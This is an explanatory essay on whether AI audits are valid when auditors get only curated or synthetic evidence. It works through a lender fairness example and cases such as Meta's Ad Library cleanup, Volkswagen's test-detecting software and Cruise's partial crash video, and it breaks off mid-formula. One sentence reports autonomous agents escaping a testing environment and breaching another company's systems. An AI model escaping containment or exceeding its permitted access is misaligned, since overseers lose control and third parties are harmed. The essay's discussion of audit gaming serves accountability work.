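# Can AI audits be valid when auditors see only synthetic or curated data?

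## What is an AI audit, and why do auditors often see only part of the data?

An AI audit is an evaluation of an artificial intelligence system, or of the organization that runs it, against stated criteria. The criteria may come from a law, an industry standard or the company's own promises. The audit's purpose is to let a regulator, a court, a customer or the public hold someone accountable for what it finds. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists several laws that now require such audits, including New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, and the European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers the largest online platforms and search engines.

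The company under audit usually holds the evidence that auditors need, and they rarely get all of it. The company may hand over a sample of its records, remove some fields or replace real customers with artificial ones, and it may have good reasons for doing so. An audit is valid to the degree that the evidence supports the auditor's claims, so the same data can support some of the claims in an audit report but not others.

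### Who audits whom

The auditee is the developer or deployer whose system the auditor examines. An internal auditor works for the auditee. A contracted auditor belongs to an outside firm that the auditee hires. A third-party auditor, in the broad sense, neither works for the auditee nor has a contract to build or run the system, so the term can include a firm that the auditee pays only to audit.

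Writers disagree about that last case. Cen and Alur reserve "third-party" for auditors whom the auditee did not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) likewise rules out any contract with the developer. *AI auditing* (2024) goes further and counts every auditor with a contract as internal, including the "independent auditors" of the Digital Services Act. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) focuses instead on access, and holds that outsiders without adequate access can expose faults but that their work is not an audit in the conventional sense.

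The disagreement over terminology reflects a practical problem. Auditors with a contract get access on terms that the auditee helped to write, while those without one are freer but often see very little. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) reports that most third-party algorithmic audits today come from separate organizations that the auditee pays.

### A lender and two groups

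Suppose a lender uses a model to approve or refuse loan applications. In one year, 5,000 people from group A and 5,000 from group B apply. The model approves 3,000 applicants from group A (60 percent) and 2,250 from group B (45 percent).

Auditors often reduce such figures to a single number. The disparate impact ratio divides the lower group's approval rate by the higher group's, which here gives 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. This lender falls short of a common threshold of 0.8. The statistical parity difference subtracts one group's rate from the other's, and zero would mean equal rates. Here it is 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15, so group B's approval rate is fifteen percentage points lower. Neither number shows why the rates differ. Applicants in group B may have lower incomes, or the model may penalize something that merely correlates with group membership, and auditors can't tell which from approval counts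 alone.

An auditor who sees only some of the applications has to estimate the approval rates. Suppose the auditor draws 200 applications at random from each group and finds 120 approvals in group A and 90 in group B. These rates happen to match the true ones, but another draw would have given somewhat different counts. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed from the sample by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated draws, usually 95 percent. Here the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.25 to −0.05 for the difference and from about 0.62 to 0.91 for the ratio. The auditor can be fairly confident that group B does worse, but cannot tell whether the lender meets the 0.8 threshold.

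That threshold comes from American hiring practice, where it is called the "four-fifths rule". The National Law Review describes the underlying analysis as a statistical method, not a theory of discrimination in its own right. The distinction has mattered more since 2026 because the US government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact liability, under which unequal results can be unlawful without proof of intent. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the federal consumer credit regulator dropped this liability from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21. It remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026). The Justice Department has issued an opinion that the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment are unconstitutional. A ratio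 of 0.75 therefore describes outcomes, and whether those outcomes are unlawful depends on the kind of loan and the state.

### What the auditor may receive

Restricted evidence differs from the full record in two ways. It may be artificial, meaning it describes no real applicant, or the auditee may have selected it, or both.

| Evidence | What the lender might provide | Artificial? | Selected by the auditee? |
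|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 400 applications that chance picks from the full log | No | No, provided the log is complete |
| Auditee's own sample | 2,000 applications of the lender's choosing | No | Yes |
| Records with fields removed | Every application, without income or address | No | Yes, by field |
| Totals only | Counts of approvals and refusals for each group | No, unless the lender adds random noise | In part: the lender may choose the groups and the period |
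| Synthetic records | Artificial applicants from a statistical model fitted to real ones | Yes | Often: the lender may choose which real records to imitate |
| Invented test scenarios | Made-up applicants to put through the model | Yes | Only if the lender writes or picks them |
| Selected internal reports | Some of the lender's own test results | Sometimes, if the tests used invented cases | Yes |

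Curated data is real data or test results that the auditee selected, filtered or edited before the auditor saw them. Its opposite is a representative sample, whose relevant properties match those of the full set within a known error. A random draw gives the auditor grounds to expect such a match. A hand-picked sample may also match, but the auditor can't tell from the sample alone.

Most of these situations have occurred in practice. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes several cases as background to its simulated audits at Oxford. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the tax administration's model for detecting childcare benefit fraud using only counts of the model's right and wrong decisions for each gender group. The institute could not query the model or look at individual files, but its analysis was used in legal proceedings as evidence of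 indirect discrimination, so restricted evidence can evidently be enough for some purposes. Missing fields were more of a problem for ProPublica, the American news organization that in 2016 audited COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Later researchers suspected that its dataset, obtained through a public records request, lacked some of the inputs COMPAS used, which may have altered the measured disparities. In France the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net had neither labelled records nor access to the family benefits agency's fraud model, so it rebuilt the model from what it knew of the design and tested the copy on invented claimants.

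A recent case shows how an auditee can curate an entire investigation. In 2026, autonomous agents from OpenAI escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside inquiry, in which three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

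Access to the system is separate from access to records. Casper, Ezell and colleagues give the usual terms in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, an auditor can only send the system inputs and study the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can examine everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and can also retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers other information about the system, such as documentation, training data, source code, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

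More of one kind of access can sometimes make up for less of another. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with differing gaps between two groups, then trained other networks to act as auditors and estimate each gap from between 4 and 100 queries. Extra queries and larger auditing networks improved the estimates more than deeper access to the model's internals did. That access became decisive when the task was to catch a developer who substituted one response for another. The classifiers had only five inputs each, and "data" in this experiment meant queries to a model, so the result does not apply directly to a lender's customer files. It does suggest that people who argue only about access to the model overlook much of what a fairness audit needs.

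### Why companies restrict the evidence

Data protection law is auditees' most defensible reason for limiting access to data. A loan file lists a person's income, debts and address, which may identify them even after the lender deletes their name. One stated goal of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation is data minimization, which means sharing no more data than a purpose requires. As Zaccour and colleagues point out, the Digital Services Act also calls on platforms to anonymize or pseudonymize personal data, but not when doing so would make the research impossible.

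Security concerns matter most to developers of the largest models, while a lender with an ordinary scoring model faces few such risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the Royal United Services Institute, sorts the dangers of outside access into seven categories, including model theft, accidental exposure and stolen credentials. Google supported the project, and a developer has an interest in how such risks look, but the concern is real because anyone who copies a model's weights has a copy of the product. Audit findings can also be dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers already withhold details of how their models might assist with chemical or biological weapons, because publishing them could help an attacker.

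Trade secrets matter to both kinds of company. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI system. They also quote California's privacy law, under which nothing in the section on risk assessments "shall require a business to divulge trade secrets". Even with only black-box access, outsiders can use a model's answers to train an imitation.

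Companies also fear that people will game their systems. Applicants who learn exactly what the lender's model rewards may adjust their forms, and people who learn how a chatbot's filters work may get around them. Auditors, in turn, worry that companies will game the audit. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test cases can change the model's behavior on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

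Some auditees also want to hide faults. Zaccour and colleagues describe the risk that an organization will hide disparities by releasing poor data while taking credit for cooperating. Outsiders cannot easily establish the motive, because a lender with a sincere privacy concern might offer the same synthetic file as one with something to hide.

Most of the legitimate reasons for limiting an auditor's access concern information leaving the company or reaching the wrong people, and a company can often prevent both while still letting the auditor check the real data. For personal data, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, recommend secure environments in which researchers analyze real records remotely. Brundage and colleagues propose that some members of an audit team read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure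 agreement, and note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers on controlled terms. To keep applicants from gaming the lender's scoring rules, the company can show the auditor the rules but prohibit their publication. The auditor can put dangerous findings in a full report for a regulator and leave them out of the public version.

Protecting model weights is harder. Hurel and colleagues recommend limiting who gets access and for how long, but they accept that deeper access makes evaluation more rigorous and also increases risk, and someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable. A wish to hide faults is the only reason for restricting access that no safeguard can address. As a rough test, if a lender refuses every secure arrangement as well as the handover of files, privacy alone becomes a less convincing explanation.

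### Three claims an audit may make

Suppose the lender gives the auditor 2,000 applications, 1,000 from each group, all from people with long credit histories. The model approved 700 from group A and 630 from group B, a ratio of 0.90.

The most modest claim is that the ratio exceeds 0.8 in the 2,000 records the auditor saw. Correct arithmetic is enough to support it, no matter how the lender chose the records. If the records were synthetic, the claim would describe people who do not exist and would be of little use until the auditor could connect it to real applications.

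A broader claim, about the data the records came from, is that the ratio exceeds 0.8 across the year's 10,000 applications. In this example that claim is false, because the approval rates among the 8,000 applications the lender withheld are 57.5 and 40.5 percent, which brings the ratio for the whole year to 0.75. To support a claim of this kind, the auditor must know how the 2,000 records got into the file and whether the log behind them is complete. Brundage and colleagues call the difficulty of confirming that a company has left out nothing material the "completeness problem". *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* adds the question of whether the auditee, its supplier or its host could have altered the evidence without detection.

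Even the complete log may not support a claim about the deployed system, which is the claim that future loan applicants need. The lender may have replaced the model since the log closed. Loan officers may overrule the model, or a separate filter may reject applicants before the model scores them. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole system by one component, and they warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. Training data can't substitute for the system either, because the same data can produce many models that behave differently, as Cen and Alur explain.

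An auditor does not have to establish these claims in order. For example, an auditor who sends invented applicants through the lender's live system learns directly how it treats them, without seeing any customer records. But this test does not show whether the invented applicants resemble real ones.

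## When has curated evidence misled regulators?

The lender with 2,000 flattering applications is invented, but several real companies have given officials or customers accurate but incomplete evidence that left them with a false impression. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory tests but exceeded emissions limits on the road. Cruise, a robotaxi company, told regulators about the first half of a crash but not the second. Meta's handling of its public advertising database is the case most like a data audit, but also the most disputed, because Meta denies misleading anyone.

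### Meta's Ad Library

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched the Ad Library in 2018. Anyone can use it to search by keyword for ads on the company's platforms. In 2024 Japanese regulators were angry about a flood of scam ads, including fraudulent investment schemes and fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Meta feared that Japan would soon force it to verify every advertiser's identity.

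A December 2025 Reuters investigation, republished in the insurance trade journal Carrier Management, described what Meta did next, based on internal documents by staff in finance, legal, public policy and safety. Staff had concluded that Japanese regulators were searching the library as a "simple test" of how well Meta dealt with scams. They wrote that they wanted problematic content to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users searched to find fraudulent ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. After a few months, according to one memo, there were fewer than 100 such ads in the latest week and none in the last four days.

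A regulator who ran those searches would have seen almost no scams, and would not have known that Meta had run the same searches in advance or how many scam ads appeared under search terms Meta had not checked. Takayuki Kobayashi, a prominent legislator in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, told a Japanese news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Meta staff cited the interview as a sign of success. Japan did not impose verification, but Reuters did not establish that the clean search results were the reason, and the communications ministry declined to comment.

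Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, replied that removing scam ads from the library is not misleading, because the company removes them from its platforms at the same time. Stone wrote that staff check the library regularly because a drop in scam ads there reflects a drop across the platform. He also denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation, and said that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year.

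Stone is right that deleting a scam ad leaves one fewer scam ad, but deleting the ads a regulator would find makes its searches a poor guide to how many remain. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running in Japan and the regulator's usual searches would find 1,500 of them. If Meta deletes all 1,500, the regulator's count falls by 100 percent while the true number falls by 15 percent, to 8,500. Before the cleanup, the searches were a crude sample with some connection to the ads they missed. Once staff used the same searches to choose which ads to delete, the regulator could infer very little about the remaining ads from a count of zero. As in the lender example, the claim about the data shown was true, but the claim about the platform did not follow from it.

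Kobayashi had other grounds for optimism. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *デジタル広告の流通を巡る諸課題への対応に関するモニタリング（令和７年度）結果* (2026), a review of how platforms police their ads, repeats the ministry's November 2024 assessment that reported cases of investment fraud on social media, and the losses from them, had been falling since that April but were still high. Some of the improvement may therefore have been real, but the search results were a poor way to measure how much.

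According to Reuters, Meta then made the method part of a "general global playbook" for markets including the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand, and staff built a long list of keywords for each country to imitate what its regulators might search for. Meta also changed the library to show only active ads by default, so ads it had already blocked no longer appeared in searches. It ran every ad that came up in a new search through the fraud filters again. Managers considered removing keyword search altogether but kept it because they expected regulators to object. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the cleanup "regulatory theater".

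The potential cost helps explain the effort. Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking the unverified ones could cost it up to 4.8 percent of its revenue. Its staff expected verification to work. Taiwan and Singapore had already required it, and Meta's own tests there found that scam ads fell by as much as 29 percent. Taiwan's digital ministry reported falls of 96 percent for investment scam ads and 94 percent for impersonation ads, but it counted narrower categories and had introduced other measures at the same time. Some of the harm moved abroad, because Meta's systems showed the blocked ads to users in other countries instead.

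Japanese police recorded 9,538 social media investment frauds in 2025, with losses of 127.47 billion yen, according to the Liberal Democratic Party's *ディープフェイク詐欺広告対策に関する提言* (2026), a set of proposals against deepfake scam ads. Both figures were up by about half on the year before. They cover every platform, and only about 40 percent of the frauds began with an ad, so they don't measure the change in scam ads on Facebook and Instagram. The party now wants the government to consider mandatory identity checks for advertisers. It cites Reuters' reporting on Meta's revenue from fraudulent ads as a reason not to rely on voluntary measures alone.

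Japan still relies on the companies' voluntary measures. In August 2026 seven ministries and agencies asked Meta, Google and three other companies to strengthen these measures, according to the Digital Agency's *Implementation of a joint request from seven ministries and agencies* (2026). They also asked each company to report how many advertisers it checked, how it checked them and how many ads it refused as a result, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's summary of the request, *SNS等におけるなりすまし詐欺広告に関する対策の強化について*. The reports on results are due in March 2027. Officials would learn much more from these numbers than from a keyword search, but the companies will compile them. The communications ministry's 2026 review had the same weakness, since it consisted of the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Meta gave several of its answers in confidence, including the number of ads it had rejected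 before publication, so outsiders cannot compare them with anything else.

Singapore has ordered Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to verify advertisers by the end of January 2027 or face fines of up to one million Singapore dollars, according to *Social media platforms must verify advertisers’ identities under new Singapore code* (Chee, 2026). Meta wants verified advertisers to bring in 90 percent of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70 percent in March (Meta, 2026). Large and established advertisers can dominate revenue, so this measure does not show what proportion of advertisers Meta has checked.

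Tech Policy Press' *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting from Widespread Fraud on Its Platforms* reports that the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, has included the Ad Library story in a court complaint against Meta. According to PPC Land's *Consumer group sues Meta over scam ads that fund billions in revenue*, the complaint goes further than Reuters did and alleges that Meta cleaned the results regulators saw while leaving other users' results unchanged. This allegation conflicts with Reuters' finding that Meta also deleted the ads from its platforms. If true, it would fit the definition of audit manipulation in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), which is a platform deliberately changing its answers to a regulator without changing its answers to other users. Reuters' account would not fit that definition, because everyone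 saw the same results, though Meta had chosen which ads to search for by guessing where regulators would look.

A separate European case concerns the scam ads themselves. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), dated December 3, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram. It found that millions of these ads had produced billions of impressions in the EU. The Commission does not mention the Ad Library or accuse Meta of tampering with evidence in this announcement, so the finding does not confirm Reuters' account of Japan. According to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), Meta "firmly" rejected the finding and said it had removed 159 million scam ads and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in the past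 year. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of its annual worldwide turnover.

The European case is still useful here because the Commission had evidence from outside Meta. Along with the company's replies to its formal requests for information, the Commission used public evidence and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian authorities. The European consumer organization BEUC had also sent evidence, according to its *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns*. Meta could not have cleaned up all of those sources by anticipating a list of search terms.

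The documents behind Reuters' reporting are also partial evidence. When Reuters published an earlier story from the same cache, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces, Stone said that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". Outsiders cannot rule this out without the rest of Meta's files. But Meta has not disputed that its staff ran the searches and deleted the ads, only how those actions should be interpreted.

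### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen, by contrast, clearly intended to mislead regulators. Car models must meet pollution limits before they can be sold in the United States, and regulators check this mainly by running cars on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen wrote engine software that recognized this test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software switched the emissions controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

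The regulators therefore saw genuine measurements of real cars, but not of those cars in ordinary driving. To compare emissions in tests and on the road, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and a Volkswagen Passat by 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. California's air regulator tested the two Volkswagens in its laboratory, where they passed.

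Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall meant to fix the cars. California tested the repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. Regulators then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained the excess emissions, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted using the software, which it had installed in about 11 million cars worldwide. The head of its American business told Congress that a couple of software engineers were responsible, but when the company pleaded guilty in 2017, it accepted an account in which supervisors had approved the software and employees had destroyed documents. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of a much larger settlement with car owners and regulators.

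This fits Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' definition of audit manipulation, except that the audit was of a car rather than a platform. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have helped, since they would all have produced the same reassuring result. The regulators had a sound basis for claims about cars under test, but not about cars in use.

### Cruise's account of a crash

On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco. A car with a human driver had hit the woman first and thrown her into the taxi's path. The taxi stopped after hitting her, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

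Cruise met several public authorities the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had issued Cruise's driverless permits, said that the company had shown it video only up to the first stop and had not mentioned the dragging. The department learned from another agency that the car had moved again after that stop, asked for the full recording and received it on October 13. It suspended the permits on October 24, partly because it found that Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its vehicles.

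Cruise answered that it had shown the department the complete video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video in the meetings but had internet trouble. They had decided to rely on the video to show what had happened, and nobody described the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish a deliberate attempt to mislead them.

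Cruise also left the dragging out of its crash reports to the federal road safety agency, and in September 2024 it agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million. Two months later, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation and paid a further $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Cruise left out a few seconds of one event, which would have made no difference to most statistics about its fleet. Those seconds mattered because they showed a different fault from the collision itself. Many human drivers might also have hit a person thrown in front of them, but the taxi then failed to recognize that someone was trapped underneath and moved off. An auditor who received a complete count of crashes, with the same short description of this one, would also have missed that second fault.

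### Accuracy claims and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has brought several cases against companies that made broad claims about AI products with little evidence. In these cases, customers rather than regulators were at risk of being misled, and the FTC uncovered the problem. The cases are still a useful comparison because neither a customer nor an auditor can learn much from an accuracy figure without the data behind it.

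Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC's complaint of April 2025, the underlying model had been developed to classify academic writing, but Workado offered the tool for much more general use. In independent testing on general-purpose text, its accuracy was 53 percent. Random guessing would score 50 percent if half the texts were written by AI. The advertised figure may have been fair for essays, but it was almost no help in predicting the tool's accuracy on a customer's blog posts or marketing copy.

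IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software, claimed that its product was free of gender and racial bias and that it had trained the system on millions of faces. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that the training images came from about 100,000 people and that the company had used software to create variants of the same pictures. Such variants can help a model work despite changes in lighting or angle, but they add no new people, so a group with few members in the original data still has few members. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision lacked the evidence to support its claim about bias.

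Evolv sells AI-based scanners that schools and stadiums use to find weapons. It advertised that the scanners could detect weapons while ignoring harmless items, a claim the FTC alleged in November 2024 was false or unsupported. In one school, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. When officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate rose to about 50 percent. A setting that finds more knives also stops more students with laptops and water bottles, and the advertising left out this trade-off. That omission was a bigger weakness in Evolv's claim than any narrowness in its test data.

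All three companies settled without admitting the allegations, and each accepted limits on what it could claim without evidence. Evolv also had to let some schools cancel their contracts. It said the case was about its past marketing and that the FTC had not challenged the technology's basic effectiveness. Because the allegations were never proven in court, these settlements are weaker evidence of wrongdoing than Volkswagen's guilty plea.

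### Facebook's data for academics

A company can also hand over badly incomplete data by mistake. From 2018 Facebook worked with Social Science One, a project to give academics access to its data, and supplied researchers with a huge dataset about the links people shared and viewed. In September 2021 the Washington Post reported that the data left out about half of Facebook's American users. The missing users were those whose political leanings Facebook could not work out from their activity, so anyone using the data to study American politics was studying an unusually political group.

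Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, noticed the problem when the figures did not match Facebook's published report on its most viewed content. Facebook apologized to the researchers, called it a technical error and began correcting the data. Nobody has shown that the company left those users out on purpose, and the people misled were academics, not regulators. But the omission affected the results just as a deliberate one would have, so auditors need to check for missing records even when a company is acting in good faith.

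Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also mention a later dispute. Academics had worked with Meta to study how Facebook's recommendation algorithm affected political polarization around the 2020 US election. Critics later objected that the algorithm had behaved differently during the study than before it. Unlike Volkswagen, Meta had not hidden the change, having publicly announced emergency measures against misinformation around the election. The critics' concern was that results from a period with unusual safeguards might not hold for Facebook under normal conditions.

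### What exposed each gap

| Case | Who relied on the evidence | What exposed the gap | The company's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Ad Library | Japanese officials, according to Meta's documents | Internal documents that reached Reuters | Denies misleading anyone |
| Volkswagen | US regulators | Road tests by university engineers | Pleaded guilty |
| Cruise | State and federal regulators | The full video, after a tip from another agency | Admitted filing a false report |
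| Workado | Customers | Independent tests on general text | Settled without admission |
| IntelliVision | Customers | An FTC investigation | Settled without admission |
| Evolv | Schools and other customers | Failures in use, then an FTC investigation | Settled without admission |
| Facebook's research data | Academics | A mismatch with Facebook's own public report | Apologized for an error |

No one in these cases found the gap by studying only the material the company had supplied as evidence. Statistical checks can sometimes reveal that a company has selected its records, but here people needed outside evidence to compare with those records. That evidence came from independent tests in the Volkswagen and Workado cases, and partly from a stabbing in the Evolv case.

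The other sources were not fully independent. Cruise recorded the video that contradicted its account, Facebook published the report that revealed the error in its data, and Meta's staff wrote the documents that Reuters obtained. But none of the companies had prepared this material for the people judging them. So a second source from the same company can be useful if the company made it for another purpose or gave it to someone else. It is less useful if the company knows in advance that an auditor will compare the two sources, because it can then make them agree.

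Meta and Volkswagen both benefited from predictable tests. Meta could guess the search terms, and Volkswagen's software could recognize a test whose sequence of speeds was public. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a platform that knows what a fairness auditor expects to see can always give answers that look both fair and honest. Companies need to know what standard they must meet, so regulators often have good reasons to publish their tests. But regulators can publish the standard and still keep some of the test cases secret.

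Besides finding the gap, regulators needed leverage over the company. California's regulators could keep Volkswagen's new models off the market and Cruise's taxis off the road, so both companies had a strong reason to explain themselves. Officials in Japan who suspected that the search results were too clean would have needed some way to make Meta produce a fuller record.

These cases cannot show how often curated evidence misleads regulators. They are known because an engineer took a measurement, a document leaked or a second agency had the video, so the list leaves out cases where regulators were misled and nobody found out. It also leaves out companies whose selected evidence gave an accurate picture, because nobody investigates a sample that turned out to be fair.

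The known cases probably also overrepresent products that outsiders can test. Anyone with the right equipment can buy a diesel car and measure its exhaust, and anyone can paste text into a detector. But each of the lender's customers sees only one decision, and the approval rates for the two groups exist only in the lender's records. If the lender picked a flattering 2,000 applications, outsiders might not find out without a leak, a lawsuit or a regulator with the power to demand the full log.

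## How much can an auditor conclude from part of the data?

Suppose the lender from the earlier example gives the auditor 1,000 of the 5,000 applications in each group. The model approved 600 from group A and 580 from group B, so the gap (group A's approval rate minus group B's) is 2 percentage points. What the auditor can infer about the other 8,000 applications depends far more on who picked the 2,000 than on how many were picked.

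### If chance picked the records

For a random sample, the standard formula gives the auditor a margin of error at 95 percent confidence:

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 1,000) ≈ 0.043

The gap for the whole year is therefore 2 points, plus or minus about 4.3, which gives a range of −2.3 to +6.3. Correcting for the fact that the auditor has already seen a fifth of the records would shrink the margin to about 3.9. The disparate impact ratio is 0.97, with an interval from about 0.90 to 1.04, so the lender comfortably meets the 0.8 threshold.

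A random draw supports this conclusion because chance rarely makes the records in the sample very different from the rest. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) explains how to calculate, before drawing the sample, the probability that the seen and unseen averages will differ by no more than a given amount. For group A, the two approval rates would differ by more than 3.4 points in only about one draw in twenty. Nobody can do this calculation for hand-picked records. *Review of Quasi-Randomization Approaches for Estimation from Non-probability Samples* (2023) recounts that the statistician Jerzy Neyman criticized hand-picked samples in 1934 and treated random selection as essential to a representative sample.

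### If the lender picked the records

Now suppose the lender picked the 2,000 applications and won't say how. The economist Charles Manski has long argued that researchers with missing data should first work out what they can conclude without assuming anything about the missing part. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) sets out the method, which needs only arithmetic in the lender's case.

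If the model refused all 4,000 unseen applicants from group A, the group's approval rate for the year is 600 / 5,000, or 12 percent. If it approved them all, the rate is 4,600 / 5,000, or 92 percent. The same steps give a range of 11.6 to 91.6 percent for group B. The gap between the groups could therefore be anywhere from 12 − 91.6 = −79.6 points to 92 − 11.6 = +80.4 points, so the auditor can't tell which group has the lower approval rate.

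If q is the share of records the auditor sees, the range for each group's rate is 1 − q wide, and the range for the gap between the groups is 2(1 − q) wide. Here q is 0.2, so the range for the gap is 160 percentage points wide. To narrow it to the 8.6 points that the random sample gave, the lender would have to disclose about 95.7 percent of its records, or 4,785 from each group instead of 1,000.

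A bigger file does not narrow the range if it covers the same share of applicants. A lender with ten times as many applicants could disclose 20,000 records and leave the range unchanged. Manski distinguishes this uncertainty from sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) likewise stresses that the remedy is better data, such as data with fewer missing values.

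Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, applied this reasoning to a poll from the 2024 US presidential race in which only about 1.4 percent of the voters contacted took part. The conventional estimate of support for Donald Trump was 54.4 percent, plus or minus 2.5 points. With no assumptions about the people who did not answer, the estimate was 50.1 percent, plus or minus 49.3 points. The 49.3 points are a worst-case typical error rather than a 95 percent margin, but that accounts for little of the difference. Weighting the answers by age or education would not have helped on its own, because it assumes that respondents and non-respondents within each category have the same preferences.

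Few people would believe either extreme, for the poll or for the lender, but less extreme selection can still cause large errors. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared official counts with 2021 surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. By May, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited from a random sample of postal addresses, was off by 4.2 points at that stage, and its stated intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. For one period in April, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people would have been. *Exploring the big data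 paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found that in India, too, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses did worse than one with 2,700.

Nobody picked these respondents to mislead anyone. The error came from a modest link between being vaccinated and answering the survey. Bradley and colleagues use an exact formula for it:

error = correlation × √((N − n) / n) × standard deviation

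N is the size of the population, n is the number of records seen, and the correlation is between a record's value and its presence in the sample. In the original example, the lender's true approval rates are 60 percent for group A and 45 percent for group B, so the new file shows the correct rate for group A and a rate 13 percentage points too high for group B. For group B, the middle term is √(4,000 / 1,000) = 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.50, so a correlation of only 0.13 between approval and disclosure accounts for the whole error. The 1,000 records from group B are about as informative as 15 drawn at random.

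*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, accepts that large surveys don't solve every problem but objects to judging a survey by this correlation alone. The framework leaves out errors other than sampling bias, and a survey with a poor overall estimate may still be useful for following trends. An auditor could similarly argue that a lender's monthly file is useful for following trends, if the lender selected records in the same way every month. Relying on such trends is risky because errors can grow over time, as they did in the vaccine surveys, from a few percentage points in January to 14 and 17 in May.

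### Assuming a limit on the selection

The auditor can assume that the lender's selection was only moderately lopsided, which is a weaker assumption than treating the file as random but a stronger one than assuming nothing. For example, within each group, an approved application might have been between half and twice as likely as a refused one to reach the auditor.

To find the lowest approval rate for group A that fits this assumption, suppose that approved records were twice as likely to be disclosed. If the lender disclosed 14 percent of refusals and 28 percent of approvals, the 400 refusals in the file came from about 2,857 and the 600 approvals from about 2,143. These add up to 5,000, with an approval rate of 42.9 percent. If refused records were twice as likely to be disclosed, the rate is 75 percent. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AccretionLink*, give a general formula, where r is the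 approval rate in the file and λ is how many times as likely an approved record was to be disclosed:

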